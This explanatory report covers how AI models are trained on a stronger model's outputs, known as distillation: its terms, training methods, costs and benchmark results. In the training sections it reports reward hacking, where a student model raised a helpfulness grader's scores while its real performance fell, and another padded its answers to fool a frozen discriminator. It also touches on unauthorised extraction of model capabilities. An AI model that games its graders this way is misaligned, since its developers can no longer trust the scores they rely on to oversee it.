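# Partial transfer of capabilities from a stronger AI model: imitation, narrow autonomy and how to measure them

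## What it means for a capability to be partly transferred

Partial transfer occurs when an AI model gains some of a stronger model's abilities without matching it overall. Usually, a developer collects answers written by the stronger model and trains the weaker model to produce similar ones. The practice is common and often legitimate, since AI companies use it to make cheap versions of their own models. But a competitor can do the same with a model it does not own, which has led to disputes between companies and between the United States and China. How much the competitor gains depends on which abilities transfer and how fully each one does.

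Coding shows how uneven the result can be. Suppose a developer trains a small model on many short programs written by a stronger one. When a user asks for a function that sorts a list of dates, the small model writes clean code that runs, much as the stronger model would. When the user then gives it a bug report from an unfamiliar project with hundreds of files, it edits the wrong file or makes no edit.

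In *Hybrid-Gym*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a coding model on successful solutions to single-file programming problems, then tested it on reported bugs in real projects. They placed every training problem inside a dummy project so that the model practised with the same tools it would need in the test, but the training still carried over poorly. Their explanation is that single-file problems almost never require a model to search for the relevant file or fit a change into someone else's code.

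### The terms

The stronger model is called the teacher and the weaker one the student. Distillation means training a student on a teacher's outputs, which is close to the definition Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert explains in a 2026 Interconnects post, *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, that the word originally referred more narrowly to a technique for matching the teacher's whole probability distribution, the likelihood it assigns to every possible next piece of text. Companies that sell access to a model over the internet do not expose that full distribution, so most of what people now call distillation is training on the text alone.

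Distillation is unauthorised when it breaks the teacher's terms or access rules, but the training works the same way with or without permission. Definitions of "adversarial" distillation vary. A 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, contrasts it with authorised distillation, which takes place inside one company or under a permissive licence. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reserves "adversarial" for extraction that serves a foreign adversary.

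Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further to reproduce example answers. When a teacher wrote the examples, this is the simplest form of distillation. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks itself, and a reward for each success makes it more likely to repeat what worked. A teacher can help by grading the attempts. A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. It gives a student more to imitate than the answer alone, so many developers hide or summarise it.

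A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that makes plans, works through multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes along the way, and acts on its surroundings, for example by creating files, with little or no human oversight. A trajectory is the full record of an agent's work on a task, including its reasoning, tool calls and corrections. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model may finish them in far less time.

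These terms allow a more exact statement of what "partial" means. The preprint *A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures* (2026) gives the aim of distillation as an inequality:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,d(S(x), T(x))\,] \le \varepsilon$$

In this inequality, x is an input from some distribution D, S(x) and T(x) are the student's and the teacher's outputs, d measures how far apart the two outputs are, and ε is a small tolerance. The inequality requires the student's outputs to be close to the teacher's on average over D, but it doesn't constrain them on other inputs. A student can therefore satisfy it for single-file programming problems and still produce any output on a large project. Closeness also doesn't guarantee correctness, since a student's program can differ from the teacher's by one character and fail to run.

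*A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines an agent's competence as the average value of its work over a given range of tasks, in a given environment and within a given budget. By that definition, the claim that a student "has the teacher's coding ability" is incomplete unless it includes the tasks, the tools and the budget.

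### Three ways for a capability to leave its developer

A developer can lose a capability to somebody else through its weights, its methods or its models' outputs.

Anyone who copies a model's weights and has the hardware to run them gets all of the model's abilities and faults, including those nobody thought to look for, without having to train anything. A developer makes the same complete transfer voluntarily when it publishes an open-weight model.

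A leak of methods transfers knowledge of how to build a model, including training techniques, design choices and lessons from failed experiments. RAND, a policy research organisation, points out that a company can keep its weights in one place and guard them, whereas these insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. The recipient must still train a model with its own data and chips, and the result may be worse or better than the original.

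A model's outputs transfer part of its capability. As CNAS points out, the follower's developer can target particular skills through what it asks and how often. This requires no access to the weights, so companies' defences around their weights do not prevent it. The teacher's developer can also limit the transfer by hiding the chain of thought, which leaves the follower less to copy. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, also raises the possibility that a model's refusals would limit a follower's success at recreating dangerous capabilities in particular.

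These routes overlap somewhat. The Google DeepMind paper cites 2024 work by Carlini and colleagues, which showed that an attacker can, over time, extract approximate weights or information about a model's architecture just by querying it. One route can also follow another. A developer might train a student on a teacher's outputs and then publish the student's weights, making every ability the student has learned available to everyone. What follows covers only transfer through outputs, because that is the route by which one ability can transfer without others.

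### Five stages of transfer

A student's progress in a domain such as coding or legal research falls into five stages.

1. Form: the student's answers have the layout, tone and conventions of the teacher's, whether or not they are right.
2. Familiar tasks: the student succeeds on tasks like those in the demonstrations.
3. Unseen tasks: the student succeeds on tasks in the same domain that differ from the demonstrations in more than detail.
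4. Narrow autonomy: the student completes multi-step jobs in a bounded domain without human help, and has no such ability outside it.
5. Parity: the student matches the teacher across domains.

This ordering is meant to keep different claims separate and is not an established standard. Each stage needs its own kind of test, because success at one stage is weak evidence of success at the next.

Form matters for an agent because it acts by writing commands in an exact format. As *SERA* (2026), a paper on coding agents, points out, a model that cannot produce valid commands cannot work as a coding agent, whatever its other abilities. A student can also learn the wrong part of the form. Xie and colleagues describe a teacher that often put its reasoning in one turn and its action in the next. The student trained on those trajectories produced turns that contained only reasoning and never called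 a tool. When the researchers joined each piece of reasoning to the action that followed it, the student learned well from the same material.

Unseen tasks can show whether a student has copied a teacher's solution or its method. Luo and colleagues illustrate the difference with an invented example in which a teacher has to make a software project work with a new version of a library. The teacher runs the tests to reproduce the failure, replaces the outdated command throughout the project, finds that this breaks something else, undoes the change, adds a small compatibility layer instead, and runs all the tests again. One student might learn only the compatibility layer, which is of no use in a project with different files and a different fault. Another might learn the procedure of reproducing the failure first, keeping the edit local, testing narrowly and then widely, and undoing whatever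 makes things worse. Testing both students on the original project would not distinguish them.

Even when a model succeeds on unseen tasks, a person still has to choose the next step, catch mistakes and put the pieces together. A model with narrow autonomy can do one class of jobs without that person. This differs from "narrow AI", which Bengio and colleagues use for a system designed for one task or a few very similar ones, such as a chess program. A model with narrow autonomy may well be a general-purpose model that answers questions on any subject, but it can finish jobs alone only within that class. A time horizon measured on those jobs is no guide to its performance on others.

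Parity is probably what most people mean when they ask whether a rival has caught up. It is hard to reach, but a model can also exceed it. Lambert recalls a time when Anthropic's flagship was Claude Sonnet, ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and he credits much of that to good internal distillation from Opus.

One model can be at several of these stages at the same time. A student might do routine data cleaning alone, solve unfamiliar algebra problems, and imitate only its teacher's manner in medicine. Models also don't always pass through the stages in order. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) tested models that their developers had specialised in fixing reported bugs, a multi-step task. The models had become much better at this but, on the whole, not at smaller programming tasks, such as completing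 or repairing a single function, even inside a codebase that supplies a large share of the standard bug-fixing test. The researchers ran each test only once and warn against reading much into small differences, so the results are better evidence that the models didn't improve at the smaller tasks than that they got worse. They use the term "meaning gap" for the difference between what a score measures and the general ability that readers infer from it.

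### Why effects can come before parity

A student model's practical effect depends less on how far it is from its teacher than on the standard a particular job requires. A company that wants its invoices sorted will care about the price and the error rate, and has no use for the teacher's superior ability in chemistry. An attacker who needs one working piece of malicious software is in much the same position. Lambert remarks in passing that current models are far better at mathematics than most people need, and for those people it hardly matters which model is best.

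The gap between student and teacher can therefore be a misleading measure of how useful the student is. A student that started far behind may close most of the gap and still fall short of what the job requires, while one that started just below the required level may become useful after closing very little of the gap.

How much of a capability must transfer to be useful depends on how much harm a failure would do. A programmer with good automatic tests can let a mediocre student model try repeatedly and keep the attempt that passes, but a hospital cannot choose drug doses that way. Price also matters. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026), an economics preprint, treats distillation as a way for smaller firms to reach reasonably high quality at much lower cost. Many buyers will accept somewhat lower quality for a lower price.

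By the same reasoning, effects can also be delayed. Many jobs require several skills, and a student that lacks one of them cannot finish the job, however well it does the rest. A model that writes good functions but cannot find the right file will not fix the bug. Buyers who have used a better model may also stop accepting what satisfied them a year earlier.

A student can also be good enough for a job but lack whatever made its teacher safe to use for it. The preprint *A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures* calls this the capability–governance asymmetry. If a teacher is safe mainly because of filters and other controls around it, a student may acquire the ability without the controls. The argument is theoretical. If it is right, an attacker would welcome the missing controls, while a buyer might not learn they were missing until something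 went wrong.

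## How a model is trained on a stronger model's outputs

A developer usually trains a student in five steps. It chooses prompts (the questions or tasks to put to the teacher), collects the teacher's answers, discards the bad ones, fine-tunes the student on the rest, and then has the student practise through reinforcement learning. The Chinese company DeepSeek described such work in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). An intermediate version of its R1 reasoning model wrote about 600,000 solutions to reasoning problems. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of other kinds, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned six smaller models on the whole set. DeepSeek owned its teacher, but a competitor using another company's model would follow much the same steps.

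### Choosing prompts

The prompts determine which of the teacher's abilities the student sees. About half of DeepSeek's examples were mathematics and a quarter were code. Both are convenient because a computer can compare an answer with a key or run a program against tests. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) instead used 200,000 prompts from a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. Such prompts are closer to what ordinary users ask, but few have a single right answer, so it is harder to tell which of the teacher's replies are worth keeping.

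A developer also has to keep test questions out of the training set, or the student's scores will mean little. DeepSeek took its mathematics problems only from competitions held before 2023 and removed any text that shared a ten-word sequence with a test question. It acknowledged that a reworded test question would get past this filter.

### Collecting and filtering answers

DeepSeek sampled several answers to each reasoning prompt and kept only the correct ones, a procedure called rejection sampling. When no simple rule could check an answer, it had another of its models judge the answer against the reference solution. It also discarded reasoning that was hard to read, such as reasoning that switched between languages.

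Rejection sampling can make the training set better than the teacher's typical work. If a teacher solves a problem one time in four, eight independent attempts will include at least one correct solution about 90% of the time. The student then trains only on correct solutions.

A model can reach the correct final answer through bad reasoning, especially on multiple-choice questions, where a guess often succeeds. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022) compared two filters on questions about dates. One kept every example with the right answer, and the other kept only those whose reasoning a person had approved. Students trained on the looser filter's examples did 5–11% better, which the researchers attributed to a trade-off between the quality of the examples and their number. This was one small test with old models, and flawed reasoning may do more damage when the student has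 to learn reasoning thousands of words long.

The strongest model is not always the best teacher. Lambert notes in his Interconnects post that researchers have often seen a particular teacher's outputs make a student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict. *OpenThoughts* (2025), a study of training data for reasoning models, tests the choice of teacher separately from the sources of questions, the number of answers to each question and the filters.

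### Fine-tuning and its two loss functions

During fine-tuning, a loss function measures how far the student's output is from its target, and the training algorithm adjusts the student's weights to reduce that loss. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The student can learn either from all the teacher's probabilities or only from the tokens the teacher wrote.

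Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained the student on the full set of probabilities. They computed these from the raw scores with an adjustable "temperature":

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

Here z_i is the teacher's raw score for option i, p_i is the resulting probability, the sum runs over all options j, and τ is the temperature. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal. For example, a teacher given a picture of a BMW might assign scores of 5 to "BMW", 2 to "garbage truck" and 0 to "carrot". At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 95%, 4.7% and 0.6%. At a temperature of 5, they are about 52%, 29% and 19%, so the student gets a much stronger signal that a BMW resembles a garbage truck more than a carrot.

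Hinton and his co-authors worked on images and speech. For text, the same loss applies at every position in an answer:

$$L_{\text{dist}} = -\sum_{t}\sum_{v \in V} p_\tau(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log q_\tau(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In this formula, x is the prompt, y_{<t} is the part of the answer before position t, and V is the vocabulary. The teacher gives token v the probability p_τ, and the student gives it q_τ, both at temperature τ. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. When the right answers are known, Hinton and colleagues added a second, smaller term that rewards the student for predicting them. They also multiplied the first term by τ², because raising the temperature otherwise weakens that term's effect on the student's weights.

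One of their experiments shows how much information the probabilities of wrong answers can carry. They trained a small network to match a larger one's probabilities on handwritten digits, but removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected a single number that made it answer "3" too rarely, the small network recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the larger network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

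The second loss function needs only the teacher's text:

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Now y_t is the token the teacher wrote at position t, n is the length of the answer, and q is the probability the student gave that token. A position adds 0.69 to the loss if the student gave the token 50%, and 4.6 if it gave 1%, so training changes the student most where it didn't expect the teacher's choice. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with a model's answers in place of a person's. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) introduced this use of a teacher's answers for machine translation, where the teacher translated the training sentences and the student trained on the translations.

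The second loss is the same as the first at a temperature of 1, except that the teacher's probabilities are replaced by 100% for the token it wrote and zero for every other token. *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 post by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, points out that randomly sampled text gives an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution. With enough samples, both losses therefore train the student toward the same target. But each sample shows only one choice at each position, so the near-misses that taught Hinton's network about 3s appear only over many samples.

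A closed API, the interface through which a company sells access to its model, normally returns text without the full probabilities behind it, so a developer can use only the second loss. *SODA* (2026), a paper on distillation from closed models, describes fine-tuning on the teacher's text as the standard method in this case. Ye and colleagues add that two models may divide text into tokens differently, so that their probabilities refer to different options and cannot be compared directly.

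This second obstacle can arise even when a company owns the teacher. DeepSeek built its six students on Qwen and Llama models, which use different tokens from DeepSeek's own models, and it describes training them by plain fine-tuning on the 800,000 examples. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by the research group Epoch AI, states in a note that these students learned from the full probabilities, but DeepSeek's account does not support that.

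### Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning

A fine-tuned student has practised only on answers that another model wrote. In reinforcement learning it practises on its own. For R1, DeepSeek had the model write 16 answers to each question, gave each answer a reward, and computed an "advantage" for each:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, G is the number of answers in the group, and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. If four of the 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then raises the probability of the right answers and lowers that of the wrong ones. If all 16 answers are wrong, their rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing from the question.

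It helps to fine-tune the model first because this leaves fewer questions on which every attempt fails. CNAS explains that a model that has already learned from good solutions can solve more of the practice problems, including harder ones, and so has more successes to learn from.

Reinforcement learning is also the hardest part of the work for a developer to take from a teacher. Lambert notes that most of its computation goes into generating attempts, and the student has to generate those itself. DeepSeek reports that it used 5,000 hours of GPU time (GPUs are the chips that run AI models) to create fine-tuning data and 142,000 to train R1 and its experimental predecessor, R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement learning alone. These figures exclude the much larger job of training the underlying base model.

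### What a teacher can do besides answer questions

CNAS lists four uses of a teacher model: generating synthetic data, supplying chains of thought, cleaning data and grading. Each gives the student model something it would not get by copying finished answers to questions its developer already had.

Synthetic data is data that a model writes, and it can include the tasks as well as the answers. A developer that has run out of good programming problems can have the teacher generate new ones, with tests that any solution must pass. The student can then attempt these problems in reinforcement learning without seeing any solution from the teacher, so it may solve them in ways the teacher would not have.

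A student trained on chains of thought is still imitating its teacher, but the text it imitates shows how the teacher reached its answer. For example, one problem in DeepSeek's data has the answer 12. A student trained only on that answer would have one or two tokens to learn from and no information about the method. DeepSeek's mathematics examples average about 6,000 tokens and include the teacher's false starts and checks of its own work. A student trained on them can learn when to check a step as well as what the final answer should look like.

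When a teacher cleans data, its own words may never enter the training set. It can remove duplicates and junk from web pages before a model's initial training, or find subtle errors in worked solutions before fine-tuning. The student then learns from material that people or other models wrote, and the teacher's ability affects only which material remains. Lambert thinks most distillation is of this kind, with developers using many of the teacher's tokens to refine existing data into a few good tokens. The number of tokens a developer buys may therefore be a poor measure of how much of the teacher's writing its student imitates.

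A teacher model can grade the student's own attempts and give it feedback. Checking that 1 + 2 = 3 does not require a capable model, as CNAS notes, but judging whether a program kept all its features when it was converted to another programming language does. Teacher grading therefore extends reinforcement learning to tasks that have no answer key.

The danger is reward hacking, in which the student learns to get higher scores from the grader without doing better work. DeepSeek observed this with a model it had trained to score helpfulness. The scores kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. DeepSeek therefore used such scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in R1's final round of reinforcement learning.

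### On-policy distillation

A student that learns only from the teacher's text never practises recovering from its own mistakes, and this matters most on long tasks. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher assesses it. A model's "policy" is its current behaviour, so "on-policy" means that the training text comes from the current version of the student. Thinking Machines Lab compares the training methods to ways of learning chess. Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and finding out only whether you won, while on-policy distillation is like playing with a coach who rates every move.

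In the company's version, the student writes an answer, the teacher computes how likely it would have been to write each of the same tokens, and training penalises the tokens that the teacher finds less likely than the student did. The loss is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \pi_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1..t}) - \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1..t})\right]$$

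π_θ is the student with weights θ, x_{1..t} is the text so far, and x_{t+1} is the next token. The expectation 𝔼 is an average over text that the student generates. The penalty is about 4.1 if the student gave the token it generated a probability of 60% and the teacher would have given it 1%, and zero if both gave it 60%.

Thinking Machines Lab illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student model treated it as an arithmetic problem and did not account for the ice melting. The tokens that began each wrong line of reasoning received the largest penalties. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty because it followed from the earlier reasoning. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have marked the whole answer wrong without locating the error.

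This extra detail means that training takes less compute. In results that Thinking Machines Lab reproduces, Alibaba's Qwen team used 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning to raise a model's score on a mathematics competition from 55% to 67.6%. On-policy distillation from the same starting point reached 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours. Thinking Machines Lab also compared distillation with further fine-tuning and estimated that distillation took 9 to 30 times less compute, but it had to extrapolate how far fine-tuning would have got with five times the data.

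Another of its experiments helps explain the saving. The company trained a model by reinforcement learning, then used that model to teach a fresh copy of the original. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than 10 training steps, whereas reinforcement learning had taken 70. Most of the effort in reinforcement learning goes into finding a strategy that works, and a student with a good teacher can skip that search. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the Chinese model families Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all use the technique.

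On-policy distillation, which trains a student on its own outputs, has limits even with full access to the teacher. The student can learn from a penalty or a reward only on text it writes, so it first needs some grounding in the subject, usually from fine-tuning. Jin, Min and colleagues found in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* that reverse KL divergence makes a student's answers less varied and gives an unstable training signal where the teacher is uncertain.

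### Versions that need only text

Thinking Machines Lab's method requires the teacher's probabilities for text the student wrote. Closed APIs normally do not supply these probabilities, but researchers have since developed versions of the method that work without them.

Ye and colleagues train a second model, the discriminator, to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. The student earns a higher reward when the discriminator scores its answer as more like the teacher's. Both models keep learning, so the discriminator adapts as the student improves. When the researchers froze the discriminator, the student began within about 300 steps to write excessively long answers that scored well. The method needs no further access to the teacher once the developer has collected its answers, in this case from OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat. Its weakness is that it rewards the student for resembling the teacher,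 whether or not the answer is correct.

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, have the teacher grade instead. For each problem, the teacher compares four of its own answers with eight of the student's and writes a rubric of 4 to 12 criteria, each with a weight. It then checks each student answer against each criterion without knowing who wrote the answer. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

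$$r_i = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_{i,k}}{\sum_k w_k}$$

The weight of criterion k is w_k, and v_{i,k} is 1 if answer i meets it and 0 if not. In one example, the student was asked for a whole-number solution to an equation that has none. An answer with sound steps but no general proof scored 0.77 under the rubric, and one that invented a derivation and guessed scored 0.23. When the same kind of judge gave each answer a single overall score, they received 0.70 and 0.55, so the invented derivation was penalized much less.

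Hong and colleagues also compared their method with on-policy distillation from the teacher's probabilities, using an open-weight teacher because its probabilities were available. On four mathematics tests, their text-only method closed 74% of the gap between student and teacher, while the standard method using probabilities closed 42%. They suggest that a teacher's probabilities reward fluent text in the teacher's style, even when its logic is wrong. In random pairs of one correct and one incorrect student answer, the rubric scored the correct answer higher about 90% of the time, while the teacher's probabilities favoured it only 35% of the time. If this holds more widely, withholding a model's probabilities protects it from imitation less than a company might expect.

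The rubrics may account for only a little of the student's improvement. With GPT-5.2-chat as the teacher, training with rubrics raised the student's score on one competition from 24% to 65%, but training with a single overall score from the same teacher raised it to 62.5%. A rubric based on only one of the teacher's answers led to a score of just 47%, compared with 61% for a rubric written without seeing any answer, probably because the first penalised valid solutions that used a different method. The main comparisons also leave out ordinary reinforcement learning against an answer key, so they do not show how much a teacher adds where a key exists. The student can reason at length but had that mode switched off, so some of the gain may come from ability it already had.

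### What the teacher's text costs

Suppose a developer wants 800,000 examples that average 8,000 tokens each, or 6.4 billion tokens in total. At an assumed price of $20 per million output tokens, the examples would cost $128,000.

CNAS says Epoch AI estimated the fine-tuning data for DeepSeek-R1 at 6.4 billion tokens, but Epoch AI's own post puts it at around 4 billion, from 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each. DeepSeek's table supports the lower figure. It lists 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in total. That many tokens would cost about $86,000 at the same price of about $20 per million. DeepSeek ran its own models and put the cost of creating its data at only $10,000 in rented GPU time.

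The $128,000 covers only the answers the developer keeps. If three in four answers fail the filter and are as long as the ones that pass, the bill rises to $512,000. The developer also pays for input tokens, the text the teacher reads. These cost little when the prompt is a short mathematics problem, but they can cost more when the teacher works on a large software project and has to read long files repeatedly.

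Training the student is an additional expense. In Thinking Machines Lab's example, the teacher used 8.5 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations to write 400,000 answers, and fine-tuning a small student on them took another 3.8 × 10²⁰. Any reinforcement learning adds to that total. The developer also has to pay the people who choose the prompts, build the filters and find out why a batch of apparently good answers made the student worse.

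## Which abilities imitation carries over and which it does not

By early 2023, several groups had trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported results nearly as good as ChatGPT's own. Vicuna's makers claimed that it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained their own imitation models to check such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). Imitation models have since become much better at mathematics and code, but the study is still a good guide to how a model can seem to have learned more than it has.

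### The 2023 study of ChatGPT imitators

The researchers started with base models of 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters, which had been through only pre-training, the initial training on general text. They fine-tuned these on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output, most of it from conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the fine-tuned models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which. They judged about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

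The students did much worse on tests with fixed right answers. On tests of academic knowledge, programming and factual questions, they scored no higher than their base models, and sometimes lower. Training on more conversations didn't help, but starting from a larger base model did.

The students had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the base model also used a list 13% of the time. A student trained on 150 million tokens did so 81% of the time, about as often as ChatGPT itself did when it answered the question again (83%). The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%.

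One example shows why the raters were impressed. The researchers asked how "actor-critic" reinforcement learning algorithms improve on the older REINFORCE algorithm. The student's answer had an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary, like ChatGPT's. But it wrongly described REINFORCE as using a separate critic for each action, when standard REINFORCE has no critic. A rater from outside the field would have had to look this up to catch the error. Using GPT-4 as the judge didn't solve the problem, since its ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers'.

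Imitation worked better when the training data covered one narrow task. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. Training on these raised the 13-billion-parameter student's score on the test from 20 to 27, compared with ChatGPT's 31. Training on the broad set of conversations instead lowered the student's score from 20 to 15.

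Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitating one behaviour is far more feasible than imitating a whole model. The result supports this conclusion but probably overstates how many facts the student learned. The test counts an answer as right only if it exactly matches a reference answer, and the 6,000 examples also taught the student to reply in a few words. For the same reason, some of the drop to 15 may come from wordier answers rather than lost knowledge.

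The researchers argued that a base model gets most of its ability from pre-training, and that imitation data, which is a thousand times smaller than the pre-training data, cannot make up for a weak base model. They listed methods they had not tried, including reinforcement learning and more careful data selection.

### What reasoning traces changed

In January 2025, DeepSeek released students trained mostly on long worked solutions, which it had filtered for correctness, instead of casual conversations. The base models were also better. The table gives scores from *DeepSeek-R1* for the students built on Qwen models, along with their teacher and GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that answers without a long chain of thought. AIME is an American school mathematics competition, MATH-500 is a set of easier competition problems, GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions,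 and LiveCodeBench uses problems from programming contests.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Student, 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
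| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

The smallest student, which is small enough to run on a phone, outperformed GPT-4o only in mathematics, scoring three times as high on AIME. On GPQA it was 16 points behind GPT-4o and not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and on LiveCodeBench it scored about half as high as GPT-4o.

Larger students did better, but with diminishing returns. Going from 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters added 27 points on AIME, and going from 14 billion to 32 billion added only 3. These students also differed in their starting models. DeepSeek built the two smallest on versions of Qwen that already specialised in mathematics, which may be why their AIME scores held up better than their GPQA scores. The starting model also mattered for larger students. A student built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 70.0% on AIME, slightly below the 32-billion-parameter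 Qwen student, but did better on GPQA, with 65.2%.

Epoch AI tried to measure the benefit of distillation by how much pre-training compute it saves. It found that distillation reduced the compute needed to reach the students' GPQA scores several-fold, and their MATH scores a hundredfold or more. It finds such a large difference between two tests suspicious, and tentatively estimates a several-fold saving for a broad range of abilities. It would also be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of abilities.

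DeepSeek also tested whether a student could have done as well without a teacher. It trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps, on mathematics, code and science problems. This model scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the student that had imitated R1. It also scored lower on GPQA (55.0% compared with 62.1%) and LiveCodeBench (40.2% compared with 57.2%). The model trained by reinforcement learning reached only 60% on AIME even when it answered each problem 64 times and took its most common answer.

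Small models gained even less from reinforcement learning alone. In DeepSeek's early experiments, it did not meaningfully improve the AIME score of a 7-billion-parameter model, which tended to repeat itself as its answers got longer. In a later attempt, a mathematics model of the same size reached 22.3%, far below the 55.5% of the 7-billion-parameter student in the table.

This comparison favours imitation partly because it leaves out the training of the teacher. R1, a far larger model, had to be trained by reinforcement learning before any student could copy its solutions, though a developer who is catching up can use a teacher that already exists. DeepSeek notes that going beyond the best existing models may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

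The R1 results are consistent with the 2023 study's main finding, that students improve on what their training data covers. About three-quarters of DeepSeek's examples were mathematics or code, and it tested the students on mathematics, science and code. It published no score for how well they recalled obscure facts. But good coverage now achieved more, since a few hundred thousand solutions were enough to teach a student to solve competition problems it had never seen.

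### New abilities or latent ones

Imitation may produce such a large gain either by teaching the student to do something it could not do before or by making it reliably use a latent ability, one it already had from pre-training. If most gains come from latent ability, a developer with a strong base model needs very little of a teacher's text, while a developer with a weak one cannot make up the difference with more of it.

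Results from small datasets give some support to the latent view. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. Its AIME score rose from about 27% to 50%, and to 57% when they forced it to reason for longer. *LIMO* (2025) reports a similar result with around 800 examples. The paper's explanation is that the model had absorbed the necessary mathematics in pre-training, so a few well-chosen demonstrations could show it how to use what it knew.

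A thousand examples are too few to teach much mathematics, but they could teach the model a new habit, such as checking each step. More data seems to help. The R1 student of the same size trained on 800 times as many examples and scored 72.6%, but it had a different teacher, so the extra data may not explain the whole difference.

Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that involved no training. They gave one model the same questions with two prompts, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and one asking only for the answer, and recorded the average difference in its activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They then translated this difference into the activation space of a second model and added it to that model's activations while it answered. Since the second model's weights never changed, any improvement had to draw mostly on abilities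 the model already had.

Transferring the difference from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to a 7-billion-parameter one raised the smaller model's score on a set of competition problems from 8.0% to 20.1%. In Google's Gemma 2 family, the 9-billion-parameter model improved from 3.0% to 60.1% on school arithmetic problems, but the 2-billion-parameter model improved only from 5.8% to 9.5%. The smaller Gemma model also gained little when it was simply asked to reason step by step. The researchers concluded that the method can only bring out abilities a model already has.

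The low starting scores exaggerate these gains, because the models had been told to give only an answer. In a harder test, where the models already reasoned step by step, a difference taken from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model raised a 14-billion-parameter base model from 61.1% to 71.3% on a mathematics benchmark. That beat the 67.8% scored by Alibaba's fully trained 14-billion-parameter model, but this is a weak comparison, because Alibaba's fully trained 4-billion-parameter model scored 75.6%. The experiment shows that base models contain considerable unused ability, but it doesn't show that imitation works by releasing it.

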